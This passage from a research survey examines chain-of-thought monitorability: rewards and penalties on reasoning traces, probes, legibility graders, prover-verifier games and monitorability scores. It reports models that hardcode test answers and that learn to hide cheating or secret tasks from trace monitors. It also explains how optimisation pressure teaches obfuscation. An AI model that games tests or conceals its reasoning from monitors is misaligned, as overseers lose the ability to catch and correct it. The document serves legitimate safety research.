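The trained score had a median of zero in all six runs, but the share of cheating programs ranged from 9% to 94%. A developer who looked only at the score would have concluded that the penalty had worked every time. The average score was also misleading, because with one measured point, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average.

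In the runs where cheating became dominant, some traces gave the answer only after the measured point, and the final program still cheated. Training had changed when the answer could be detected but not what the model did.

The penalty may still have had some effect. In the one run without a monitor, 98.4% of programs cheated. Three other runs used a probe that read the activations at the wrong position, so its score stayed near zero from the start and hardly influenced training. All four of these runs ended with heavy cheating, compared with three of the six runs that had a working penalty. If the penalty had made no difference, there would still have been about a one in six chance that the three runs without heavy cheating were all among those six.

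Zhou and Tao stress that three seeds per version are enough to show that a zero score is compatible with both outcomes, but too few to show how often each occurs. The three better runs might also have started cheating if training had continued beyond 120 steps. All runs only weakly restrained the model from drifting from its original behaviour, and cheating is common in that setting.

They also point out that the penalty compared each rollout with the others for the same question, so rollouts received no penalty if the whole group committed early. If seven rollouts scored 0.1 and one scored 0.3, the last would receive a penalty of about 2.6, the same as if the scores were 0 and 1. The penalty always pushed rollouts to commit later than the rest of their group, and a score near zero was easy to reach. A penalty with a fixed target might behave differently.

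Another weakness of the score is that it treated two programs as the same only if their text matched apart from spacing. A short program that returns one fixed answer is easier to reproduce exactly than a general solution, which can be written in many ways. An honest run might therefore score zero because the wording of the programs differed, even if the model had chosen its approach early.

ProFIL avoids some of these problems. Its threshold is fixed and does not depend on the rest of the group, and the probe reads a copy of the model that training cannot alter. *Drop the Act* also includes several checks for gaming:

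- GPT-4.1, given only a written description of faithful reasoning, judged 49 of 100 LiveCodeBench traces faithful after ordinary GRPO and 73 of 100 after ProFIL.
- Another judge compared pairs of traces and found the one from ordinary GRPO more padded in 57% of pairs on LiveCodeBench, 58% on MMLU-Redux, 71% on GSM8K and 72% on tool use.
- The researchers forced new answers during and after training, and the frozen probe still separated performative traces from the rest perfectly.
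- A new probe trained on the updated model gave similar results to the frozen one, with performativity on LiveCodeBench falling from 0.290 to 0.069.

The two checks with probes would probably miss the kind of failure Zhou and Tao found. If a model learned to keep forced answers from revealing the correct answer until late in the trace, new forced answers would lead to the earlier steps being labeled as real reasoning, and a probe could match those labels perfectly. The frozen probe's perfect score is also surprising because its AUC on ordinary held-out traces had been only 0.928.

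The judges do not rely on forced answers, so their verdicts are better evidence that the traces improved. But the verdicts only partly match the probe's results. The paired comparison showed a large difference on GSM8K, where the probe had flagged just three of 500 traces, and a small one on LiveCodeBench, where the probe's results showed the clearest improvement.

None of these checks covers cheating, because the ProFIL experiments had no deliberate loophole for the model to exploit. A closer comparison would be to train a model with ProFIL on Zhou and Tao's programming task and count the programs that fail the hidden tests. One difficulty is that a probe trained on agreement with correct programs might not recognise an early decision to cheat.

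## Training for readable and informative traces

ProFIL and the penalties on early commitment need a detector that estimates when the model decided. Other training methods reward traces that a reader can follow and check, or use to predict the output, without trying to locate the decision. If these rewards also led models to disclose early decisions, developers could avoid the detectors' errors.

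Readability alone doesn't achieve this, because it depends on the sentences and not on the model's state when it wrote them. In the coat example, the model writes "£80 looks right, since the percentages match" two steps after it has settled on £75. That sentence is easy to follow but misleads the reader about what the model will answer.

### What scores for legibility and coverage leave out

Emmons and colleagues use a language model to grade traces for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Both scores run from 0 to 4. To count as fully legible, a trace must be in the same language as the question. Their instructions to the grader include these examples, in which the model being graded correctly answers that a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4 has a hypotenuse of 5.

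| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full derivation from Pythagoras' theorem | 4 | 4 |
| Full derivation in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Only the step √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Full derivation, then a switch to an invented theorem that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last trace ends by rejecting 5, so a reader would expect the model to answer 2.92. The trace still gets full marks because the reasoning needed for 5 appears somewhere in it. Emmons and colleagues chose this rule to detect missing or unreadable reasoning, and they leave faithfulness and contradictions between trace and answer to other tests. Under these rules, moving the announcement in the car-park trace from step 12 to step 3 would change neither score.

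They apply the scores only to hard tasks that the model solved, because the trace of an easy task may be a post-hoc rationalisation. This excludes the easy recall questions on which Boppana and colleagues found most of DeepSeek-R1's performative text. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% for legibility and 98% for coverage.

One rule does give credit for a statement about how the model decided. If the model states in its trace that it guessed at random on a multiple-choice question, the trace gets a coverage score of 4. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that a model could work out the answer silently and claim to have guessed. A reward for announcements would have the same loophole if it relied on the model's own report of when it decided. Emmons and colleagues also advise against using the scores as a training objective, since a model might learn to satisfy the grader.

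### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Training for legibility began with the worry that people would be unable to check the work of very capable models. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them correct or incorrect.

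The remedy was a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores how likely they are to be correct. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
2. They train the prover with reinforcement learning. A prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that do.
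3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

The algorithm subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. If the result is above zero, the solution earns that amount when it suits the prover's role and loses that amount when it doesn't. Every other solution earns −1. Suppose four solutions from the helpful prover score 2, 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting the average gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first solution is correct and the second is wrong, they earn 1.5 and −0.5. The last two earn −1 each even if they are correct, so the prover has to write solutions that the small verifier can follow.

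After several rounds, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Training went well when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that range, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

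When the prover was rewarded only for the verifier's score, it tended to learn convincing wrong solutions, and the contractors' accuracy did not improve significantly over the rounds, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The main experiment used an answer key to tell convincing correct solutions from convincing wrong ones. The equivalent for announcements would be an independent record of when the model decided, which an answer key does not contain.

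Kirchner and colleagues define legibility by whether someone can check a solution, regardless of how the prover reached it. A model that knew the answer from the start could therefore write an ideal solution. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its trace into a readable proof, partly because pressure on the trace itself might encourage a model to hide its intentions. An overseer would then read the proof to check the answer and the original trace to learn how the model reached it.

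### Traces that other models can continue

A trace can also serve as instructions for another model. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, trained a "speaker" to write traces that "listener" models could continue to the same answer. They call the method REMUL. It cuts each trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives every partial trace, along with the question, to three listeners with about 14 billion parameters each. The reward is the number of matching answers:

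$$r_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}[a_{ij} = a]$$

Here $a$ is the speaker's answer and $a_{ij}$ is the answer that listener $i$ reaches from partial trace $j$. If seven of the nine continuations end in the speaker's answer, the reward is 7, whether or not that answer is correct.

This resembles the free-continuation test for early decisions, except that other models write the continuation. It also shares that test's weakness on easy questions, where the listeners can match the speaker's answer by solving the problem themselves. In the car-park case, the listeners would read the head teacher's email too. If the email swayed them the same way, the speaker would earn the full reward for a trace that hid the email's influence.

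The researchers trained two speakers, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 1,250 reasoning questions. They tested whether the models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. For Qwen3-14B, they also measured how much of its trace the model needed to answer correctly when forced to answer early, and how much inserting mistakes into the trace harmed its answers. Higher scores on the last two measures suggest the model relies more on its written reasoning. The table gives Qwen3-14B's averages over four benchmarks.

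| Training | Accuracy | Hint acknowledged | Reasoning needed | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reward for mentioning hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

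Adding the listener and correctness rewards together produced a model that was less accurate than the original and acknowledged hints slightly less often. During training, the correctness reward stagnated while the listener reward rose slowly. REMUL therefore trains with the listener reward alone first, then fine-tunes a small set of added weights on correct answers, computing the loss only on the answer. This recovered the accuracy, but the faithfulness scores fell slightly from their peak. Such fine-tuning might teach the model to give the right answer even when its trace supports a different one.

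REMUL's gains in acknowledging hints are small. On one benchmark, the rate rose from 56.7% (34 of 60 changed answers) before training to 59.3% (35 of 59) after. On the largest benchmark, with over 1,200 changed answers, it rose by 2.8 percentage points. A trace counted as acknowledging the hint if it contained a listed phrase such as "I agree" or "Hint", so it could count without admitting any influence. REMUL also made Qwen3-14B slightly more likely to adopt the hinted answer, from 38.6% of cases to 41.8%.

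Rewarding models for mentioning hints increased how often they did so by more than 12 points, but both measures of reliance on the trace got worse. Rewarding announcements could have a similar result, because a model can learn to make one kind of disclosure more often without its trace becoming more faithful in general.

A speaker could get REMUL's reward by naming its answer in the first quarter of the trace, since the listeners would probably copy it. Training would then reward hasty guesses as well as early announcements. The results don't suggest this happened much. Stating the answer early should make forced answers correct sooner, but on three of the four benchmarks the model needed more of its trace than before to answer correctly.

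REMUL also reduced backtracking. Words and phrases such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Maybe" fell from an average of 4.2 to 3.8 per trace, with declines on all four benchmarks. This made the traces more direct, and a grader scored them as slightly more legible. The lost hesitation may not all have been performative, because Boppana and colleagues found more backtracking in traces where the model's internal confidence changed. A reward for smooth traces could therefore remove genuine signs of doubt.

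### Rewarding information about the output

Anwar and colleagues reward a trace for making the model's own output more predictable. Their measure is conditional mutual information, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. They estimate it from the group of rollouts that GRPO produces anyway. For a prompt with $n$ rollouts, let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives the output of rollout $i$ after the trace of rollout $k$. The reward for rollout $i$ is

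$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in the output. The fraction compares the output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after every trace in the group, including its own.

In a group of four traces, for example, an output might have a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.3 after each of the other three. The average is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.45, so the output is twice as likely after its own trace as on average. The logarithm of that ratio is log 2, or 0.69. If the output has 20 tokens, the reward is (log 2) / 20, or 0.035. The table shows how the result varies.

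| Probability after own trace | Probability after each of the others | Value before dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | log 4 = 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | log 0.4 = −0.92 |

A model could raise its average reward by improving only the traces that are already informative. Anwar and colleagues prevent this by capping the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile. All traces above the cap get the same reward, so training concentrates on the less informative ones. This matters for oversight because a model could do harm in the few cases where its trace reveals little.

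Another danger is that the model invents a code. It might learn to write "It is close between B and C" whenever it will choose B and "B and C are close" whenever it will choose C. The trace would then predict the output perfectly, but a human reader would learn nothing. To discourage this, the method limits how far the outputs that follow a given trace can depart from those of the original model. For a prompt $x$ and a trace $z$, the measure is the chi-squared divergence, which sums over the possible outputs $o$:

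$$D = \sum_o \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o \mid x, z)^2}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o \mid x, z)} - 1$$

Suppose the original model chose B and C equally often after a trace, and the new model chooses B 90% of the time after the same trace. Then $D$ = 0.9² / 0.5 + 0.1² / 0.5 − 1 = 0.64. In one experiment the limit was 0.4, so this change would have exceeded it. The algorithm gives the limit more weight whenever the measured divergence exceeds it. The model can still write different traces, as long as each trace leads to roughly the same outputs as before.

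### Repairing damaged traces

Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on models whose earlier training had made their traces less informative. In one experiment, they trained GPT-OSS 120B to write shorter traces, which cut the median length on GPQA-Diamond from 881 tokens to 261. The geometric mean of the legibility and coverage scores fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the new objective raised it to 3.66, recovering 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. They used the scores only for testing, as Emmons and colleagues advise.

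The gain in this experiment may come mostly from longer traces. A control model rewarded for each extra token of reasoning did about as well. Recovery was also weaker on other questions, at 42% on a broad knowledge benchmark and 24% on competition maths.

The second experiment gives better evidence. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to write Python programs that cheated to pass the visible tests, and pressure from a monitor had taught it to keep the cheating out of its traces. After further training, a monitor that read only the traces looked for cheating on new problems. The last two rows show the method without one of its two safeguards.

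| Training | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| No focus on uninformative traces | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| No limit on changed meanings | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The control model's traces were about as long as the full method's (233 tokens compared with 237), but the monitor flagged only 3.9% of its cheating, so length explains little of the improvement. Without either safeguard, the monitor caught more cheating but raised many more false alarms, and fewer programs were correct.

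Even with the full method, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating. But the share of all programs with undetected cheating fell from 85% to 17%, mainly because there was less cheating overall.

In one task, the model had to write a program to convert degrees to radians, and the visible tests used 90 and 60 degrees. The starting model described the general formula in its trace, then submitted a program that returned stored answers for those two inputs. A trained model submitted much the same program but wrote in its trace that it was "only handling these specific cases". The monitor flagged only the second trace.

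Such admissions are the revelation an overseer would hope for, but the drop of more than two thirds in the cheating rate is replacement. Anwar and colleagues separated the two effects with further tests. When the starting model had to continue from its own traces, 12.0% of its programs were correct. When it continued from the trained models' traces, 47.6% were, almost the same as when the trained models wrote the code themselves. So training had changed which traces the model wrote, and those traces already led the starting model to correct code more often. To test for revelation, they compared only the starting model's usual kind of cheating, in which the program checks for a test input and returns its stored answer. The monitor flagged 1.4% of this cheating before training and 42.4% after.

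About a third of the trained models' traces contained a copy of the program, which could also explain why the traces became informative. But when the researchers deleted the copies, the monitor still flagged 35.6% of the cheating.

### Models with undamaged traces

On models that had not lost monitorability, the gains varied with the task. GPT-OSS 120B's score on GPQA-Diamond started at 3.79, so close to the maximum that there was little room to improve. It rose to at most 3.84, with a median trace 44% longer. The model's accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly on three benchmarks.

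A more useful test for early decisions measured whether a monitor could predict the outcome from an unfinished trace. A distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters responded to harmful requests from three benchmarks. At successive points in the trace, a monitor predicted whether the response would be safe, and a probe made the same prediction from the model's activations. The table shows balanced accuracy, where random guessing scores 50%.

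| Benchmark | Monitor, before | Monitor, after | Monitor, reward for length | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 61.4% | 68.5% | 73.6% |

The traces became somewhat shorter on all three benchmarks, so longer text can't explain the gain. On HarmBench, the starting model often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe response. Among the unfinished traces that led to safe responses, the share with such a plan fell from 68.8% to 23.6%. The drop was much smaller on the other two benchmarks, from 51.2% to 44.0% and from 64.0% to 58.9%.

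Anwar and colleagues also measured how much cutting the trace short changed the chance of an unsafe response, and found that training did not increase this effect. The responses depended on the written reasoning no more than before, but they were easier to predict from unfinished traces. A successful reward for announcements would have the same effect on a model that still decided early. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not locate the commitment points or count how often the model said it had decided.

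On the programming task, by contrast, the outcome depended much more on the trace after training than it had before. The same objective can apparently make a trace influence the output more or describe it better, and a developer can't tell from the monitor's accuracy which has happened.

Another test checked for stretches of reasoning that measurably changed the probability of the model's eventual answer. GPT-OSS 20B judged whether people had behaved wrongly in real-life stories. The share of traces with at least one such stretch rose from 15% to 18%, and from 24% to 32% when the prompt favoured one answer. With 95% intervals of about seven to nine points either way, these differences could be due to chance. The traces also became about twice as long, and the influential stretches made up a smaller share of them.

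Reasoning can change the answer and still be bad. In one story, a man learned of an affair from a friend and then lied about it to the friend's wife. The original model judged that he was in the wrong, and no part of its trace had much effect on that verdict. After training, the model wrote in one passage that the man had not known about the affair, which contradicts the story. With that passage, the share of continuations that excused him rose from 10% to 90%.

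### Control over the trace and other limits

Training that makes traces more informative might also teach a model to control what it writes in them, which would help it hide things later. Anwar and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS 120B with instructions that restricted its reasoning text in nine ways. The original model complied in 3.2% of cases, and the model trained to write short traces complied in 9.1%. After recovery, the model complied in 8.2% and 9.3% of cases for two settings of the limit.

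A model has fewer chances to break a rule in a short trace, so compliance was adjusted for length. It was 6.1% before recovery and 6.0% or 7.0% afterwards. The objective had little effect on control and didn't reverse the increase in control that came with the earlier compression, even though it recovered more than half of the lost monitorability score. The test measured only whether the model could follow such instructions, not whether it would conceal something unprompted.

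Anwar and colleagues say that further work is needed to establish whether the gains persist under more training and deliberate attempts at evasion. Their objective addresses missing information, but a trace could still be hard to read, or a monitor could misread it. The estimate compares only the rollouts in one group, and scoring larger groups takes much more compute. This would be a particular problem for agents that take many steps, because sampling alternatives for them requires a lot of compute.

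### Why the objective ignores the time of the decision

Nobody has tested whether this objective reduces the disclosure gap, but we can infer some of its effects from the formula. Suppose the head teacher's email makes the model almost always output the same sentence recommending B. The output then has the same probability, say 0.99, after every trace in the group. The reward is log(0.99 / 0.99) = 0 whether a trace announces B at step 3, at step 12 or not at all. If the prompt alone determines the output, the trace adds no information about it. Anwar and colleagues show this with a toy model in which a constant output gives zero mutual information.

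The timing of the announcement doesn't affect the score, even when the choice varies between rollouts. Suppose two of four rollouts recommend B, two recommend C, and every trace names its choice somewhere. Each output is nearly certain given two of the traces and nearly impossible given the other two, so every rollout gets log 2 before division by length. The formula scores the output after the complete trace, so an announcement in the last line is as informative as one in the third line.

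A model's outputs usually vary in wording even when its decision doesn't. If the model always recommends B but explains the choice differently each time, a trace can be rewarded for previewing the explanation's wording. GRPO can amplify such small differences in reward, so training might make the trace match the explanation more closely while neither mentions the email.

The objective also gives models little incentive to state the answer explicitly. On 50 GPQA questions, Anwar and colleagues found that adding the final answer to the end of a trace raised the average score by only 5%, and replacing all the reasoning with the answer raised it by under 3%. The original reasoning already made the output almost as predictable as the answer did.

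A developer could make the reward depend on timing by scoring the output after partial traces, much as REMUL does. An announcement at step 3 would then help at every later cut, but waiting until step 12 would be too late to help at any of them. This method would also reward a model that picked B or C at random in step 1 and kept to it. It would still give zero reward when the prompt determines the output, because the scoring model can already predict that output from the prompt alone.

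An outside reader wouldn't know that. If a separate model gave B a one in three chance after reading the file and 95% after reading "I have settled on B", the announcement would be worth log(0.95 / 0.333) = 1.05, and more the earlier it came. But the reasoning model would then be training against a particular reader, which Anwar and colleagues designed their objective to avoid.

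## What optimisation pressure does to the trace

Rewarding announcements would train the text of the trace, and earlier attempts to train that text have sometimes made it less truthful. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described the best-known case in March 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could pass the tests without solving the problem. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model wrote short, open plans to tamper with them. When the researchers also penalised traces that mentioned such plans, the model wrote long traces that looked like honest attempts and gave at most a faint hint of the tampering to come. Zhou and Tao summarise that such a penalty can suppress the visible evidence faster than the behaviour.

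An announcement reward encourages admissions, while Baker and colleagues' penalty discourages them, but both have the same weakness. A model can satisfy either by changing only what it writes.

### Rewards and penalties from a monitor

MacDermott and colleagues (2025) compared several training incentives while controlling for accuracy. Training that set the model against a monitor made its traces less monitorable. Anwar and colleagues report that rewarding the model when the monitor judged it correctly brought only limited and inconsistent gains. They suspect that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model little guidance on how to change its trace. A disclosure gap would give finer guidance, since a gap of three steps earns a higher reward than a gap of twelve. But the detector must be able to tell three steps from twelve, and the probes that Scalena and colleagues tested often missed the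 exact sentence.

Later results are more encouraging. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that pose the same task with and without an added cue, such as new evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to underperform or an incentive to deceive. In one of their three methods, a frozen copy of the model gets private guidance on describing the cue and writes example traces, including some in which it rejects the cue. The model then learns to write such traces without the guidance. Another method uses reinforcement learning, with language models judging the trace and the answer.

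All three methods generally improved monitorability on twelve tasks from a separate benchmark, with several monitors, though the gains varied a lot between models and monitors. The researchers knew which cue the model should mention, which may explain part of their success, but a developer who wants a model to announce early decisions usually doesn't know in advance what caused those decisions.

Penalties sometimes lead to honest behaviour instead of concealment. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) describes training against a deception detector in a programming environment where models naturally learn to cheat. Some models kept cheating and added a justification that got past the detector. Others stayed honest, but only when the detector's penalty was large enough and a second penalty kept the model close enough to its original behaviour.

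### When a trace reward conflicts with the outcome reward

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to predict which trace rewards do damage. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, present this framework as a way to tell when a developer can optimise traces without seriously threatening their legibility. It splits the total reward into two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{out}} + R_{\text{trace}}$$

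The outcome reward depends only on the prompt and the output, and the trace reward only on the prompt and the trace. The two can be aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. They are aligned if the text that earns the trace reward also helps the model earn the outcome reward, as when a maths model is rewarded for writing down intermediate results. They are orthogonal if earning one has little effect on earning the other. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language comes close to this, although it slightly reduced performance.

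Rewards on the output and the trace conflict if the reasoning needed for a high-scoring output cannot appear in a high-scoring trace. Under Baker and colleagues' penalty, for example, the highest-scoring output came from cheating, but the highest-scoring trace could not mention it. Kaufmann and colleagues produced such a conflict on short Python problems. Zhou and Tao report that under this kind of reward, a model can keep the unwanted behaviour but stop discussing it.

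On this account, a reward for announcements is harmless when announcing an early decision does not reduce the model's other rewards. The simplest case is maths with an answer key, where the grader checks only the final number. A model that writes "I have settled on £75" at step 7 gets the same outcome reward as one that does not announce its decision.

The car-park recommendation has no answer key, so a developer might use a language model to grade how carefully the bids were weighed. If that grader sees the trace, "I have settled on B" at step 3 would probably lose marks, even though the announcement reward encourages it. The model could avoid this conflict by deliberating for longer, which the developer might welcome, or by settling at step 3 and announcing at step 12, as before.

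The conflict is stronger when the early decision is a shortcut that the developer punishes. In the invented example below, a model can always pass a programming test by returning a stored answer, while an honest solution passes 30% of the time. Passing earns a reward of 1, and announcing the decision promptly earns 0.2. In the last column, the developer also deducts 1 for every shortcut a monitor catches. The monitor catches 80% of announced shortcuts and 10% of unannounced ones.

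| Behaviour | Average reward, no deduction | Average reward, with deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly and announces | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut and announces it | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and keeps quiet | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Without the deduction, the model gets the most reward by cheating openly, which gives the overseer a true trace of bad behaviour. The deduction makes silent cheating the better strategy. The announcement bonus would have to exceed 0.6 before honest work earned more reward than silent cheating, and a bonus that large would also strengthen the incentive to guess early. Confessions avoid the conflict because an admission never lowers the reward for the answer.

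A conflict can also come from a part of the algorithm that nobody thinks of as a trace reward. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model normally covers the trace as well as the answer. If the reference copy would write an announcement at some point with a probability of 0.1%, and the trained model does so with a probability of 90%, the expected penalty there is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.001} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.999} \approx 5.9$$

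If the drift penalty has a weight of 0.02 and the algorithm sums it over the trace, the announcement lowers the reward by 0.12. That is small compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer, but it cancels more than half of a 0.2 bonus. The penalty also favours traces that resemble the reference copy's ordinary deliberation, even after the model's behaviour has changed. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a strong drift penalty helped keep models honest, so a developer can't simply remove it. Applying it only to the output might be a reasonable compromise.

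### Measuring monitorability

Researchers mostly measure changes in a trace's monitorability with a score that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Fu and colleagues describe three kinds of test on which the score is based. An intervention test adds something to the prompt and checks whether a monitor can see its influence in the trace. A process test checks whether the trace of a correct answer contains a valid route to it. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can detect a property of the behaviour that testers have labelled separately, such as cheating on a task that has no honest solution.

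The intervention test suits the head teacher's email. A tester runs the car-park task many times with the email and many times without it. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of runs that recommend B with and without the email. Some of the runs with the email would have chosen B anyway, so the test asks the monitor to flag only the share that the email can account for:

$$R_{\text{effect}} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

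If $d$ is the share of B recommendations that the monitor flags when the email is present, the score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{R_{\text{effect}}}\right)\times\sqrt{s_1 s_0}$$

Here $s_1$ is the share of traces the monitor correctly leaves unflagged when the email is present but the model doesn't choose B, and $s_0$ is the share it leaves unflagged when there is no email. The score runs from 0 to 1.

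In an invented example, 80 of 100 runs with the email recommend B, compared with 20 of 100 without it. The email accounts for 60 of the 80, so $R_{\text{effect}}$ is 0.75. The monitor flags 48 of the 80, so $d$ is 0.6 and the first factor is 0.8. If $s_1$ and $s_0$ are both 0.9, the score is 0.72.

The first factor assumes that all 48 flags fell on runs the email had changed, which would mean the monitor caught 48 of 60. But 20 of the flags could have fallen on the runs that would have chosen B anyway. The monitor would then have caught only 28 of 60, or 47%, and the score would be 0.42. Fu and colleagues prove that the usual formula gives an upper bound on the detection rate and derive the matching lower bound:

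$$\max\left(0, \frac{d + R_{\text{effect}} - 1}{R_{\text{effect}}}\right)$$

The choice of bound can change the conclusion. After one training method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 12.45 points on one task by the upper bound but lost 6.22 by the lower. The bounds are equal when the behaviour never occurs without the cue, so testers should choose cues that point to answers the model would rarely give without them.

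The score does protect against one kind of empty phrase. If a model writes "the email has influenced me" whenever there is an email, the monitor will flag every such trace, including those where the model picks A or C, so $s_1$ and the whole score will be zero. But if the model rarely picks A or C when there is an email, the tester has few traces from which to estimate $s_1$. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of their datasets with a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to test items dominated by noise.

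None of the three tests measures when the model decided. The car-park model would score the same whether it disclosed the email's influence at step 3 or at step 12. A developer would need to measure the disclosure gap separately.

### Damage from rewards on the output alone

Rewarding a model's output can damage its trace even if the developer never rewards or penalises the trace itself. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that supervising only outputs can teach a model to obfuscate its traces, and that this obfuscation carries over to other tasks, as Zhou and Tao report.

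Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied a more ordinary flaw, a reward that doesn't match the instruction. They trained two copies of each model on the same prompts, rewarding one for doing what the prompt asked and the other for doing something else. A monitor then read the instruction and the trace and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated aim. The table averages the second copy's results over three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, each trained three times.

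| Task | What the flawed reward paid for | Outputs that did it | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.21 |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Favouring the one from Google's Gemini | 98% | 0.02 |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing some tests but not all | 62% | 0.16 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that broke the instruction. In the first task, some outputs ran to three times the limit even though the model had mostly reasoned in the trace about how to stay within it. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to models reasoning about what the prompt asks while still learning to produce what the reward favours.

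A model can misbehave in this way without planning to deceive. If it has learned to write long answers, it may never decide to exceed the limit, so it would have no decision to announce and rewarding announcements would not correct the behaviour. The prompt and the reward could also diverge in the announcement training. If a model is rewarded for writing "I have settled on B" early, the reward gives it no incentive to disclose that it is writing this to get the reward.

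They fix this by describing the reward in the prompt. They collect rollouts that earned different rewards and have a language model propose descriptions of what the reward seems to favour. They keep the description that most improves an untrained model's reward, and add it to the prompts during training. The traces then mention the flawed aim in blunt phrases such as "We need to produce buggy solution". This raised the monitorability score by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on which of two versions they used. The method needs no prior knowledge of the flaw, so it is attractive for finding out what an announcement reward has taught. However, it does not reveal the step at which a model chose its answer.

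The programming results also varied widely between runs. For the smallest model, the average score was 0.27 and the standard deviation between runs was just as large.

### Control over the trace

A model that can control what its trace contains can more easily conceal a decision. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) measured this ability by adding instructions about the trace, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case, to more than 13,000 benchmark tasks. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across thirteen reasoning models. The models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Bigger models complied somewhat more often, and all complied less often when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on maths cut compliance by more than a factor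 of ten.

Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning can also increase control, as can training on text written by other models. The earlier result for a single maths run evidently doesn't hold for reinforcement learning in general. The paper also found that better pretraining and some architectural changes help models reason without a trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

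In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) used harmless-looking training to give a model unusual control over its chain of thought. They took 15,000 maths problems that GPT-OSS 20B had solved and had GPT-5.5 rewrite each trace in the voice of a character, keeping the answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples, none of which involved hiding anything, so that it would reason in the requested voice.

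In the main tests, the model had to complete a visible task, such as a maths problem, and a secret one, such as a coding task. A monitor saw the visible task and the trace. The scores below use a simpler form of g-mean², which multiplies the share of successful secret tasks that the monitor flagged by the share of ordinary traces that it did not flag.

| Model | Instruction to hide the second task | Monitorability score |
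|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.94 |
| After persona training | No | 0.68 |
| After persona training | Yes | 0.22 |

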